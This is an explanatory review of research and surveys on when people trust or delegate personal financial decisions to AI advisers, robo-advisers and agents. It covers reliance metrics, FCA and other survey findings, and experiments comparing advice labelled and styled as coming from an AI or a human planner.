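# When people would trust an AI with their personal finances

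## Advice, delegation and trust: the terms and how they are measured

People now ask AI systems what to do about savings, debts, pensions and investments, and some let the systems read their bank accounts or spend money for them. In Britain about 16% of consumers used AI for at least one personal finance task in April 2026, according to *AI Consumer Research* (2026), a Yonder survey for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. Most of them wanted something summarised or explained. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board asked for, reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300bn sits in low-interest accounts.

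Researchers have developed terms to distinguish what makes a person accept an AI's advice, or hand it the decision, from whether the person ends up better off. Evidence on one question is easily mistaken for evidence on the other.

### Kinds of tool

A robo-adviser is a service that uses an algorithm to propose an investment portfolio based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire covers topics such as risk and income, and may have a few questions or a few dozen. Robo-advisers appeared around 2010. *In Design and Humans we Trust* (Breuer, Breuer and Renerken) distinguishes "half service" robo-advisers, which let the customer change the proposed portfolio, from "full service" ones, which require the customer to accept or reject it as a whole.

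A bank's own assistant answers questions inside the bank's app. A known firm backs it and has its own products to sell.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI assistants that are not sold as regulated financial advisers. They will discuss mortgages among many other subjects, and they have only the financial information that the user types in, uploads or connects.

An AI agent can answer questions and also take actions, such as moving money or making purchases. The label describes an ability, so the kinds overlap. For example, a chatbot with access to a bank account and permission to make payments is also an agent. The legal duties for each kind differ a good deal, even when the interfaces look alike.

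### Levels of delegation

For example, a saver might have £10,000 in an account that pays almost no interest. She plans to put £2,000 into a fund of shares from around the world and leave the rest in cash. The AI would put £6,000 into the fund and leave £4,000 in cash. What happens next depends on how much of the decision she has delegated to the AI.

If the AI only recommends, the user reads the answer, perhaps asks why, and then decides what to do. A bad recommendation costs her nothing until she acts on it.

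If the AI acts with permission each time, it opens the investment account, prepares the £6,000 purchase and waits for her to approve it. She still makes the final decision, but she is now checking a finished job, and refusing takes more effort than agreeing.

A saver can set rules in advance and let the AI act alone within them. For example, she might require at least £3,000 in cash and allow only funds with low charges. The AI then moves money each month, and she finds out from her statements. Because she uses her judgement only when writing the rules, the danger is that she leaves something out. Suppose she forgets to mention the £5,000 car she means to buy in March. The AI keeps £4,000 in cash, as the rules allow, and she has to sell part of the fund in March at whatever price it then fetches.

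Mills describes a longer spectrum of five human roles, the last three of which ("consultant", "approver" and "observer") match these levels. Mills argues that as AI takes on more, early questions about accuracy and reliance give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. In the FCA's survey, people's willingness fell as the AI's autonomy rose. The far end of the range is older than chatbots, though, as customers of full-service robo-advisers have for years let software run a portfolio, doing a narrow job under narrow rules.

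### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an adviser is competent and acts in their interest. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat it as an attitude. These definitions all describe a state of mind. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, whatever they say about trust. Appropriate reliance is following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

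The saver can have any of these without the others. She may fully trust the chatbot's answer but not rely on it, leaving the £10,000 where it is because opening an investment account is tedious. She may think the chatbot unreliable but follow its advice anyway, because the tax year ends on Friday and she has nobody else to ask. She may also be wrong to trust and follow the advice, if it is bad.

Breuer and colleagues found that trust and reliance diverged in an experiment with portfolios and real payouts. Of their 219 participants, 135 got investment advice from software alone, and 84 got it on a video call from a bank employee who read out what the same software had produced. People on the call reported more trust, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but at a given level of trust they moved less towards the advice. That second result is weak, since it reached only the 10% significance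 level, and only after the researchers controlled for personality and culture. It is still enough to show that a trust score cannot replace a measure of behaviour.

Appropriate reliance is the hardest of the three to measure, because the researcher must know which advice was good. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. About half checked only whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. By that measure, a person who already agreed with correct advice appears to have relied on it well, though she may not have weighed it at all. Ten of the studies therefore count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice and one of the two was right.

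| First choice | Advice | Final choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held out against bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Took bad advice (over-reliance) |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those where their first choice was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their answer, out of those where their first choice was right and the advice was wrong. Suppose someone starts wrong and gets good advice 12 times, and switches 9 times, for a relative AI reliance of 0.75. She also starts right and gets bad advice 8 times, and keeps her answer twice, for a relative self-reliance of 0.25. She followed good and bad advice equally often,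 75% of the time, so her 0.75 doesn't show that she can tell them apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly reports separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, counting only cases where people initially disagreed with the advice.

Many studies of money only ask people what they would do. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 Americans written advice for someone else's financial problem and recorded "intended reliance", meaning whether they would feel comfortable following it. Participants did not move any money. Their answers on trust predicted their answers on intended reliance better than anything else did, as one would expect of two questions on the same form.

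### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degrees. The person gives a first answer, sees the advice and gives a final answer. Then:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a saver plans to put 20% in shares, an AI advises 60%, and she settles on 40%, her weight on the advice is (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 20%, 1 if she moved to 60%, 1.25 if she moved to 70%, and −0.25 if she dropped to 10%. Researchers often trim values outside the 0 to 1 range to the nearest end of it. The measure is undefined when her first answer matches the AI's advice, because the denominator is zero.

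People usually move less towards advice than they should. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The benchmark for an adviser about as good as oneself is 50%, because if two guesses miss by similar amounts, independently and with no lean to one side, their errors partly cancel when averaged. More generally, if the saver's typical error is *s* and the adviser's is *a*, the best weight on the advice is *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *a*²). That gives 0.5 when the errors are equal, 0.8 when the adviser's are half the size of the saver's, and 0.2 when they are twice the size. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of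 advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted to how good the adviser was, but they still favoured their own view and on average missed 13% of the possible gain in accuracy.

A high weight on advice is not good in itself. The saver's weight of 0.5 took her from 20% in shares to 40%, halfway to the advised 60%. If 60% is right for her, given her plans, she moved too little. If 30% is right, the same weight took her from ten points too low to ten points too high, and a weight of 1 would have left her thirty points too high. If she needs all the money next spring and should hold no shares, any move towards the advice did harm. The formula for the best weight also breaks down when the adviser's errors all lean one way, as they would if someone profited from the bias.

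A portfolio is a list of holdings rather than a single number, so Breuer and colleagues divided the distance between the final and recommended portfolios by the distance between the first and recommended portfolios. A score of 0 means full acceptance and 1 means no movement, so the scale runs the opposite way to the earlier one. The saver's move from 20% to 40% in the fund again scores 0.5. If she instead reaches 40% in shares by putting the extra £2,000 into a single company, she still took half the advice if only the share of money in shares is measured. Measured across all her holdings, her score is about 0.87, which means she took very little of it.

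### Where the research began

The modern debate over whether people avoid algorithms began with two papers, which disagree partly because they measured reliance differently.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done, or how American states ranked for airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in every study, and on the airline task the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. But participants who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, 610 had seen the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Confidence in the model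 fell after people saw its mistakes, while confidence in the human mostly held up after larger ones. Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern algorithm aversion, and the term now covers any preference for human judgement even where the algorithm does at least as well.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured weight of advice instead. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Weight of advice was 0.45 among those who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm was smaller when people chose between it and their own estimate, and among experienced forecasters, who were less accurate as a result.

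The findings fit together better than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, when it concerned how people respond after seeing one err. Participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. A follow-up to the 2015 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied what happens when people can adjust the algorithm's output.

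The average aversion has since turned out to be small. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined experiments on 76,142 people and found an effect of −0.21 standard deviations against AI, which approached zero in the most recent years. Context seems to matter more than general attitudes to AI. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Some financial tasks, such as projecting a pension pot, are calculations, but others are much more personal, such as deciding whether to retire early to look after a parent.

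### Why money is a hard case

The laboratory tasks above had known answers, often revealed within seconds. Some money questions are nearly as clear. Someone who pays 25% on a credit card balance and earns 4% on savings should generally pay off the card, and can check the arithmetic. Kapadia and colleagues sorted financial decisions by their stakes, by how much depends on outside events, and by how easily a person can verify the advice. The saver's decision about her £10,000 depends heavily on outside events, and advice about it is hard to verify. The right split also depends on her tolerance for loss and on when she needs the money, so no single answer would suit everyone.

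Investment returns take a long time to show whether an adviser is good. Suppose one portfolio is better than another by an average of one percentage point a year, and the yearly gap between them typically varies by about ten points either way. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the average gap is 10 ÷ √*n* points. The one-point advantage reaches twice that uncertainty, the usual rough standard for telling skill from luck, only after 400 years. Last year's return mostly reflects the market, so a saver who judges an AI by it may drop a good adviser after a bad year, much as participants dropped the better model, or keep a poor one after a lucky year.

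Advisers may also gain from what they recommend, which is a conflict of interest. Mills expects this conflict to take a new form as people use AI to search for and compare products, because whoever owns the AI tools may influence which products people see and how they are ranked. In the FCA's survey, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend what benefits companies. But being concerned does not help a saver know which recommendation to refuse. If two funds hold identical shares but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%, the more expensive one is a dominated product, meaning that it leaves the saver worse off than the alternative whatever the market does. If the shares grow by 6% a year before charges, £6,000 becomes about £18,500 after twenty years in the cheaper fund and about £14,500 in the more expensive one. Both balances have more than doubled, so a saver who only ever held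 the more expensive fund has no obvious reason to complain.

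## Surveys: what people say they would need

Surveys can put the same question to thousands of people, including those who have never asked an AI about money. They record beliefs and intentions well, but they measure how much people rely on AI only through what people remember and report.

The most detailed survey is the FCA's, which the research company Yonder carried out as evidence for the Mills Review. Yonder questioned 5,026 people online, all of whom had a current or savings account, as 98% of UK adults do. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet skills so that the sample would resemble account holders as a whole.

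### How British users treat the advice

Of the 16% of respondents who used AI for personal finance, 72% had it summarise or explain something, and 61% gave it information and asked what to do. About a quarter uploaded documents such as bank statements. Only 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, which is roughly 2% of everyone in the survey.

People used AI most for matters they would otherwise take to an expert. Nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year used AI in the process, as did around a third of those dealing with pensions or investments and about a fifth of those dealing with current accounts.

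Yonder also asked the 630 people who had used AI when choosing a financial product what they did afterwards, and let them give more than one answer. Most compared the AI's advice with information from a provider or another source, ranging from 62% for credit cards to 80% for home insurance. On average, about a fifth followed the advice, from 14% for vehicle insurance to 25% for credit cards, and few ignored it. For investments, 78% compared the advice, 18% followed it and 6% ignored it. Each product's group is only part of the 630, so differences of a few points between products mean little.

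A fifth probably understates the AI's influence. Someone who checks the AI's choice of savings account on a comparison website and then opens that account has both compared and followed the advice, but may tick only the box for comparing. According to JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026), 73% of Canadians who use AI for financial advice act on it, but "act on" is looser and could include taking up one suggestion out of five. Neither Yonder nor JD Power knew whether the advice was good, so neither could measure appropriate reliance.

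### Three levels of delegation

To see how willingness changes as AI takes on more, Yonder described imagined products in five areas: insurance, switching financial products, borrowing, saving and investing, and moving money between accounts. Each person saw three versions of a product from one area. In the first insurance version, the AI only reviews someone's policies and points out where they may be paying too much. In the second, it can also renew or switch a policy if the person agrees each time. In the third, it renews, switches or adjusts cover on its own, following instructions such as keeping costs down while maintaining a set level of cover, and notifies the person of the changes.

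The table gives the percentage who would definitely or probably use each version.

| | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| People who have used AI | 48 | 40 | 28 |
| Insurance | 46 | 39 | 24 |
| Switching products | 39 | 31 | 21 |
| Borrowing | 35 | 31 | 21 |
| Saving and investing | 34 | 28 | 20 |
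| Moving money between accounts | 24 | 21 | 16 |

Letting the AI act reduced support less than letting it act without asking. Support fell by six points when the AI gained the power to act, and by another ten when it no longer asked permission. For insurance, support fell by seven points and then another fifteen.

Insurance probably came top because people expected to gain from it. When the AI only recommended insurance, people who thought it would save them money outnumbered those who thought it would cost them money by 42 percentage points, compared with 32 points across all five sets. Saving and investing stayed close to the average at every level of autonomy. The differences between products shrank as autonomy rose. Insurance and moving money were 22 points apart when the AI only gave advice, and 8 points apart when it acted alone. About 1,000 people saw each set, so the margin of error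 is two or three points, and the differences between switching, borrowing and investing at the highest level are too small to be reliable.

The low score for moving money is odd. Yonder's slide describes this case as AI having direct control over moving money, but in the first version the AI only watches the account and warns the owner if, for example, there is too little to pay a bill. Even so, only 24% wanted it. Perhaps people felt they didn't need it, since 42% of all respondents said one of their main reasons for not using AI was that they could manage their finances without help.

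The FCA reported the 20% as 11 million UK adults who are likely to use AI that acts autonomously when it announced the Mills Review. Most of the 20% said they would "probably" use it. Only 4% of respondents, or about 2 million people by the same calculation, said they would definitely use it, while 41% said they definitely would not.

Yonder also asked what effect each version would have. When the AI only recommended, people who expected it to make mistakes less likely led those who expected the opposite by 20 points. When it acted alone, those who expected it to make mistakes more likely led by 13 points. At every level, more people expected it to increase the risk of scams and fraud than to reduce it, by 6 points at the lowest level and 19 at the highest. Between those two levels, the lead of people who expected benefits fell from 25 points to 14 on saving time, from 32 to 12 on saving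 money and from 31 to 6 on making finances easier to manage.

### The conditions people name

Yonder listed twelve things that might make people more likely to use AI for their money and let them choose up to three. The most common choice was clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%), followed by a proven record of accuracy and reliability (30%). Next were being able to opt out easily or speak to a human at any point (22%), understanding how the AI makes decisions and what it does with data (21%), and saving a significant amount of money (21%). Only 13% chose an offer from a financial provider they already trusted, and 11% chose a recommendation from friends or family.

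Another 24% ticked "none of the above". The FCA describes them in its summary as people nothing would persuade, but their answer doesn't show that. No other option fitted someone who would use an AI if their employer's pension scheme supplied it, or someone who already uses AI happily. Among the other respondents, 42% chose clear rules and 39% a proven record.

No single reassurance was chosen by more than a third of people, which Yonder takes as a sign of how uncertain they are. The low figures are partly due to the survey format. Respondents had three choices among twelve options, so the average option could not score above 25%.

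American respondents chose similar top conditions, but in much higher shares. *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that the financial technology company FIS ran with the research firm Kantar in September 2026. Asked for their top three conditions for trusting an AI assistant with their money, 58% chose a refund guarantee for mistakes and 56% chose access to a human who can review and override its decisions. Differences in wording may help explain the higher shares. A refund guarantee is more definite than "clear rules", which leave people to guess what they would get back. FIS also asked what people would need in order to trust AI, while Yonder asked what would make them more likely to use it, and it is easier to name a condition for trust than to predict one's own behaviour.

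Respondents to other surveys also wanted a person to turn to. In TD Bank's *2026 AI Insights Report*, 48% of Americans said that human oversight, or being able to take a decision to a person, would raise their confidence in a bank's use of AI. The figures were 46% each for data security and for openness about the use of AI. YouGov found in October 2025 that 83% of adults in Great Britain considered human support important when choosing a financial provider, and 61% said they would be likely to switch if theirs removed it.

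How people rank the conditions depends heavily on the options a survey offers. TD Bank's list of things that raise confidence did not include refunds or compensation. When the bank asked which single consideration mattered most, 31% chose protection of customer data and 11% chose clear accountability for errors. Data worries were also the most common barrier in the FCA survey, where 59% ranked distrust of what AI would do with their information among their top three. People who avoid AI because of data worries may still ask for compensation when given a list of safeguards.

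### What goes with willingness

Yonder also estimated which expected benefits are linked to willingness to use the product, without asking people to name them. It had each person's answers on eight possible effects, such as whether the AI would save them time or take more of it. A statistical model estimated how much each answer helped predict whether that person would use the product. Yonder expressed the results as shares of importance that add up to 100%, so each effect would get 12.5% if all eight mattered equally.

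| Expected effect | AI recommends | AI acts with permission | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 16.0 | 15.2 | 11.6 |
| Less stress about money | 13.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Saves money | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Better decisions | 13.2 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Makes managing money easier | 12.8 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| More knowledge of own finances | 11.8 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Fewer mistakes | 10.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
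| Less risk of scams and fraud | 9.4 | 11.0 | 13.5 |

At the two lower levels of autonomy, people value saving time most. When the AI acts alone, saving time ranks seventh, and the top three benefits are less stress, fewer mistakes and less fraud. Yonder concludes that people see the simpler products as a convenience but judge an autonomous one by whether it is safe without supervision.

At the highest level, only 4.5 points separate the most important driver from the least important, and "fewer mistakes" leads "less fraud" by a fifth of a point. Yonder gives no margins of error for the shares, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The trend across levels is more believable, because the shares for mistakes and fraud rise at each step and the share for time falls.

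The model also doesn't match the conditions people named. Only 9% chose saving a significant amount of time as something that would make them more likely to use AI, yet time ranks first in the model at the lower levels. People may prefer to give cautious reasons, or may not know their own. But the model's ranking is also uncertain, because someone who likes the idea of an AI assistant will tend to say that it saves time, reduces stress and prevents mistakes. If the eight answers rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects, and their shares come out nearly equal, as they did here.

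### Protection that does not exist

The condition most people named was protection if something goes wrong, and many believe they already have it. Yonder asked what someone could do if things went wrong after using a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for advice about investment options. The choices included two routes that are not open to these users: complaining to a firm that must consider the complaint fairly, and going to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms.

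Only 40% of respondents knew this. Another 39% did not know either way, and 21% chose at least one route that does not exist. Among people who use AI for their finances, 41% chose a non-existent route.

People who use AI for finance were about as likely to answer correctly (39%) as people overall (40%), but only 20% of them said they did not know, half the overall figure. Using AI for money may make people feel that somebody must be responsible for it, or people who assume they are protected may be more willing to try it. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, people who are mistaken about the law can believe that their main condition for trusting an AI has been met, and their trust is then less well founded than they think.

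### Why reported use differs so much

Other surveys give very different impressions of how many people use AI for money. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey conducted with the brokerage Edward Jones. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) covers 18,152 people in 23 countries. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults. The Irish Times' *Trust in AI’s financial acumen reaches almost 40%, neobank survey suggests* reports a poll by the online bank Bunq of people in seven EU countries, including 1,000 in Ireland.

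| Survey | Who the share refers to | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | UK account holders | Uses AI for at least one personal finance task | 16% |
| Gallup, from Kemp | US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year | Sought guidance from AI tools | 18% |
| Verasight | US adults | Has used AI for finances or investing in any listed way | 25% |
| EY | People in 23 countries | Used AI to support saving and investment decisions in the past six months | 49% |
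| Bunq, from The Irish Times | Irish respondents | Has used AI to make personal financial decisions | 49% |
| TD Bank | US adults | Uses AI to help manage their finances | 55% |

Gallup's 18% is a share of the three-quarters of Americans who had sought guidance, so about 13% or 14% of all adults got it from AI. But InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) gives the 18% as a share of all US adults.

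The wording of a survey question alone can change a figure several-fold. In Verasight's sample, 25% had used AI for their finances in some way, but only 14% had researched financial topics with it, 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment. EY's 49% is similarly higher than the 14% who had let AI choose a financial provider and the 11% who had let it manage their finances with little or no human involvement.

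TD Bank's 55% has the broadest wording in the table. The bank's press release, TD Bank (2026), describes people who use AI "to aid their financial management decisions", which could reasonably include using a spending tracker in a bank's app. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reported the figure as the share who had asked models such as ChatGPT and Claude for financial advice. That reading is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from almost the same week of February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots for any purpose, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

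Use of AI for personal finances did not grow from 10% to 55% in a year, although TD Bank's two annual reports give those figures. Ipsos ran the first survey and Big Village ran the next. TD Bank's *AI Insights Report* (2025) gives 10% as the share using AI "to manage personal finances", a narrower description than the later one. The 10% is also hard to reconcile with the bank's headline that year that 61% of millennials were already using AI to manage their finances (TD Bank, 2025). Millennials made up about 28% of the bank's 2026 sample. If their share was similar in 2025, millennial users alone would have been 17% of all adults. Between the two surveys, the share comfortable with AI for budgeting rose only from 60% to 62%.

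Samples differ too. Gallup drew its 5,075 American adults, aged 21 and over, from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). TD Bank's respondents came from an online panel of people who had agreed to take surveys. Weighting can give such a panel the right mix of ages and incomes, but it cannot correct for unmeasured enthusiasm for technology. Sampling does not fully explain the differences in results, because Yonder also used an online panel and got one of the lowest figures.

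Reported use of AI also varies by country. In Bunq's survey, about three-quarters of Spanish respondents said they used AI to manage their money better, while 49% of Irish respondents said they used it for financial decisions. EY weighted its 23 countries equally, so Denmark counts as much as India despite having far fewer people. EY describes its samples in India, mainland China, Brazil and Japan as representative only of people online.

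Survey sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Bunq has an AI assistant, and EY's release describes an opportunity for banks, insurers and wealth managers. Edward Jones employs human advisers, and its executive David Chubak called the gap between use and trust good news for them, according to InvestmentNews. FIS sells technology to banks and concludes that banks that build AI around customers' expectations "will earn the trust to do more". None of this shows that a sponsor biased the answers, but sponsors have a say in the questions and in which number to headline, so an outsider cannot separate their influence from that of the wording.

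### Why reported trust runs from 3% to 62%

Survey estimates of trust vary even more than those of use, but much of the range disappears when the answers are compared on the same basis. TD Bank's 62% combines the 15% who trust AI "a great deal" with the 47% who trust it "somewhat", and it concerns whether AI gives honest and reliable information in general. Gallup's 3% counts only American adults with "a great deal" of confidence in AI's expertise in managing money.

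When only strong answers about general information are counted, TD Bank's 15% is close to the 19% in the FCA survey who trusted AI tools "a lot" or "completely" to be accurate. When the subject is money and milder answers are included, about three in ten Americans told Gallup they had at least some confidence in AI. In the FCA survey, 26% considered such tools a reliable source of financial information or advice, and 19% told YouGov they were confident that AI can help make the right financial decisions. These money figures fall in a much narrower range, from about a fifth to three-tenths, although the wording still varies.

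A single trust score also mixes belief in an adviser's competence with belief in its good intentions. YouGov asked about both, and 19% of respondents believed in AI's competence, while 15% agreed that AI services from financial providers act in customers' best interests. Almost half disagreed that these services do so, and 31% of all respondents disagreed strongly. In the FCA survey, 57% trusted AI to explain things clearly and 53% to give useful guidance, but only 16% trusted it to avoid misleading them and 15% to handle personal information responsibly.

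Many people seem to use whatever financial guidance is cheap and convenient, whether or not it is the source they trust most. In Gallup's survey, 79% of American adults had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, but among those who sought guidance, only 32% consulted one, while 73% did their own research online. Morga cites cost as one reason younger adults in particular go without an adviser.

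### Age, income and experience

Willingness falls with age in every survey that reports results by age. In the FCA survey, 27% to 30% of people under 45 would use AI that acts alone within rules, compared with 22% at ages 45 to 54, 14% at 55 to 64 and 7% at 75 and over. The drop is steeper in the FIS survey, where 61% of Americans aged 30 to 45 said they were ready to hand day-to-day money management to an AI assistant, compared with 33% of those aged 46 to 61 and 3% of those aged 70 or more. One year's answers cannot show whether today's 30-year-olds will be as willing at 60, when they have a pension to lose.

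The effect of income is less simple. In Britain, 48% of people with household incomes of £100,000 or more would use an AI that only recommends, against 25% of those below £15,000. But the people Yonder classed as financially vulnerable were almost as willing as the richest group (46%), and slightly more willing at the highest level of delegation (28% against 25%). Gallup found a milder version of this pattern among people seeking guidance, with 21% of those under financial stress using AI, against 15% of those it calls financially fulfilled. The stressed group were also much less likely to have a professional adviser (14% against 60%). So some of the keenest users have little other help, and a bad recommendation could hurt them most.

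EY reports greater confidence among graduates, but its comparison is unreliable because the two figures measure different things. It compares the 52% of graduates who find AI very or extremely helpful for financial advice with the 25% of people with a high school education who "use" it for that.

People with more experience of AI tend to be more willing to use it for their finances, and Yonder suggests that interest could increase as people become more familiar with it. In its own survey, however, regular use went with almost no extra willingness unless people also trusted AI to admit when it does not know something or to avoid misleading them. Among people who use AI at least monthly, 51% of those with that trust would use an AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of those without it and 20% of the whole sample. The trusting group were also more than twice as likely to believe, mistakenly,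 that they could complain if AI advice went wrong (39% against 18%).

### Intentions, imagined products and the order of questions

In the FCA survey, 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, while about 2% had given one ongoing access to any of their data, accounts or software. Some people who say they would but haven't may be waiting for a product they like. Others will be like the saver who trusts the chatbot's answer but leaves her £10,000 where it is. Surveys can also understate willingness, since someone who tells Yonder they would never let an AI act may agree to it when their own bank offers it in its app. Ted Paris, who leads analytics and AI at TD Bank in the United States, told American Banker that the bank's survey alone "isn't sufficient for us to go out and define a service offering".

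Yonder always showed the three versions in rising order of autonomy, so everyone read about two less autonomous AIs before judging the one that acts alone. This may have lowered the 20% figure by making the last version sound more drastic, or raised it if people who had accepted the milder versions wanted to be consistent. Yonder could have settled this by showing each person only one version or by varying the order. Until someone does, the drop from 36% to 20% is good evidence that people prefer to keep a say, but weaker evidence of how much they value it.

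Yonder's product descriptions begin with "An AI can" and leave out which firm is behind the AI, what it costs and who pays for its mistakes. Respondents had to fill in those details, and one person may have pictured their bank while another pictured ChatGPT. Protection was the condition they chose most often, but none of the fifteen descriptions offered any, so the survey cannot show how many more people would accept an AI that came with it. Yonder could have tested this by describing the same autonomous AI to everyone, adding a guarantee of compensation for half of them, and comparing the two halves.

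## Experiments comparing AI and human advisers

In surveys, people say how they would treat an AI's advice, usually without seeing any. In an experiment, researchers can give participants actual advice and vary whether it comes from an AI or a person. If they assign participants at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the adviser, because the groups should have similar attitudes toward AI at the start.

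Researchers comparing AI and human advisers have trouble keeping the advice the same. They can give both groups identical text under different names, so that only the name can explain a difference in responses, but a chatbot and a financial planner would never write identical text. Letting each adviser write its own answer is more realistic, but people may then prefer one adviser because its answer is better.

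### The adviser's name and the adviser's style

Kapadia and colleagues varied the name and the writing separately. Their eight financial decisions cover every combination of high or low stakes, dependence on outside events and ease of verification. Whether to share a flat or rent alone is low on all three, and what to do with a large holding in one company's shares is high on all three. Each of the 285 participants judged advice on four decisions, which produced 1,140 sets of ratings.

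ChatGPT, instructed to act as a neutral AI financial assistant, wrote the first version of each piece of advice, and a researcher checked it. The team then rewrote it by hand in two other styles. The version in the style of a professional planner had a measured tone and connected the decision to longer-term goals. The version in the style of an online forum was chatty and drew on personal experience. All three versions kept the same facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. One hundred participants saw the texts with true labels, 92 saw them without labels, and 93 saw them with false labels, so some read the AI's text labelled as a planner's.

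The table gives differences in standard deviations. Brackets mark those that could easily be due to chance.

| Rating of the advice | Planner's style instead of AI style | Forum style instead of AI style | Planner label instead of none | AI label instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, well reasoned, fits the situation | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.19 | (+0.08) |
| Acknowledges risks | (−0.06) | −0.15 | (−0.03) | (−0.09) |
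| Could harm or mislead | −0.25 | −0.13 | (−0.17) | (−0.14) |
| Source seems knowledgeable | +0.14 | −0.17 | +0.23 | (+0.05) |

Style affected more of these ratings than labels did. People found the planner's style clearer than the AI's and thought advice written in it less likely to do harm. The AI label had no detectable effect on any of the four ratings, so these results give no sign that people rate advice lower merely because an AI gave it. The planner label did help, and it made the source seem more knowledgeable by a larger margin than the planner's style did.

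In the final judgements, the planner's style raised ratings of overall quality, trust and intended reliance by about a fifth of a standard deviation each. The planner label raised them by similar amounts, although its effect on trust could be due to chance. The label estimates are less precise because each participant saw all three styles but only one labelling arrangement. These effects are small. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen rating of the planner's text would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI's text about 56 times in 100.

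Participants also ranked all three versions of a new scenario side by side. The planner's style came first for 47%, the forum's for 29% and the AI's for 24%. Among those who saw no labels, 21% ranked the AI's first. When asked what had influenced their ranking, 66% chose clear reasoning and 7% chose the source.

The experiment may exaggerate the disadvantage of AI style. The AI texts contained no contractions and never used "I", while real chatbot answers the team collected for comparison had about one contraction per 100 words and scored lower on a measure of formality (0.53 against 0.82). A chatbot can also write like a planner if someone asks it to. Kapadia and colleagues warn that this style can suggest expertise and responsibility that nobody has supplied.

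The first report on the same experiment put more weight on the labels. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) found that the AI's text was rated 0.47 standard deviations higher in overall quality with a planner's label than with no label, while ratings of the planner's own text changed little under other labels. The team later tested whether a label's effect depended on the style of the text and found no sign of this in any of seven ratings. It is therefore safer to conclude that a planner's label slightly raises ratings of any text than that AI advice gains most from a false label.

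### What 82.9% of the variance means

The largest figures in the study come from statistical models that explain 75.9% of the variance in trust and 82.9% of the variance in the 1,140 answers about intended reliance. These models include the same participant's other ratings of the advice, and the model for intended reliance includes their rating of trust. Without those ratings, the style, the label, the type of decision and how familiar the participant found it explain about 11% of the variance in trust and 15% of the variance in intended reliance.

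Most of the improvement therefore comes from answers that the participant had just given on the same form, and one rating can predict another without causing it. For example, a participant who already believes in clearing a credit card balance before buying a laptop might like advice that agrees with her, and so rate it clear, safe, knowledgeable and trustworthy. Her prior opinion would have produced all four ratings, and clearer text might not have changed her trust.

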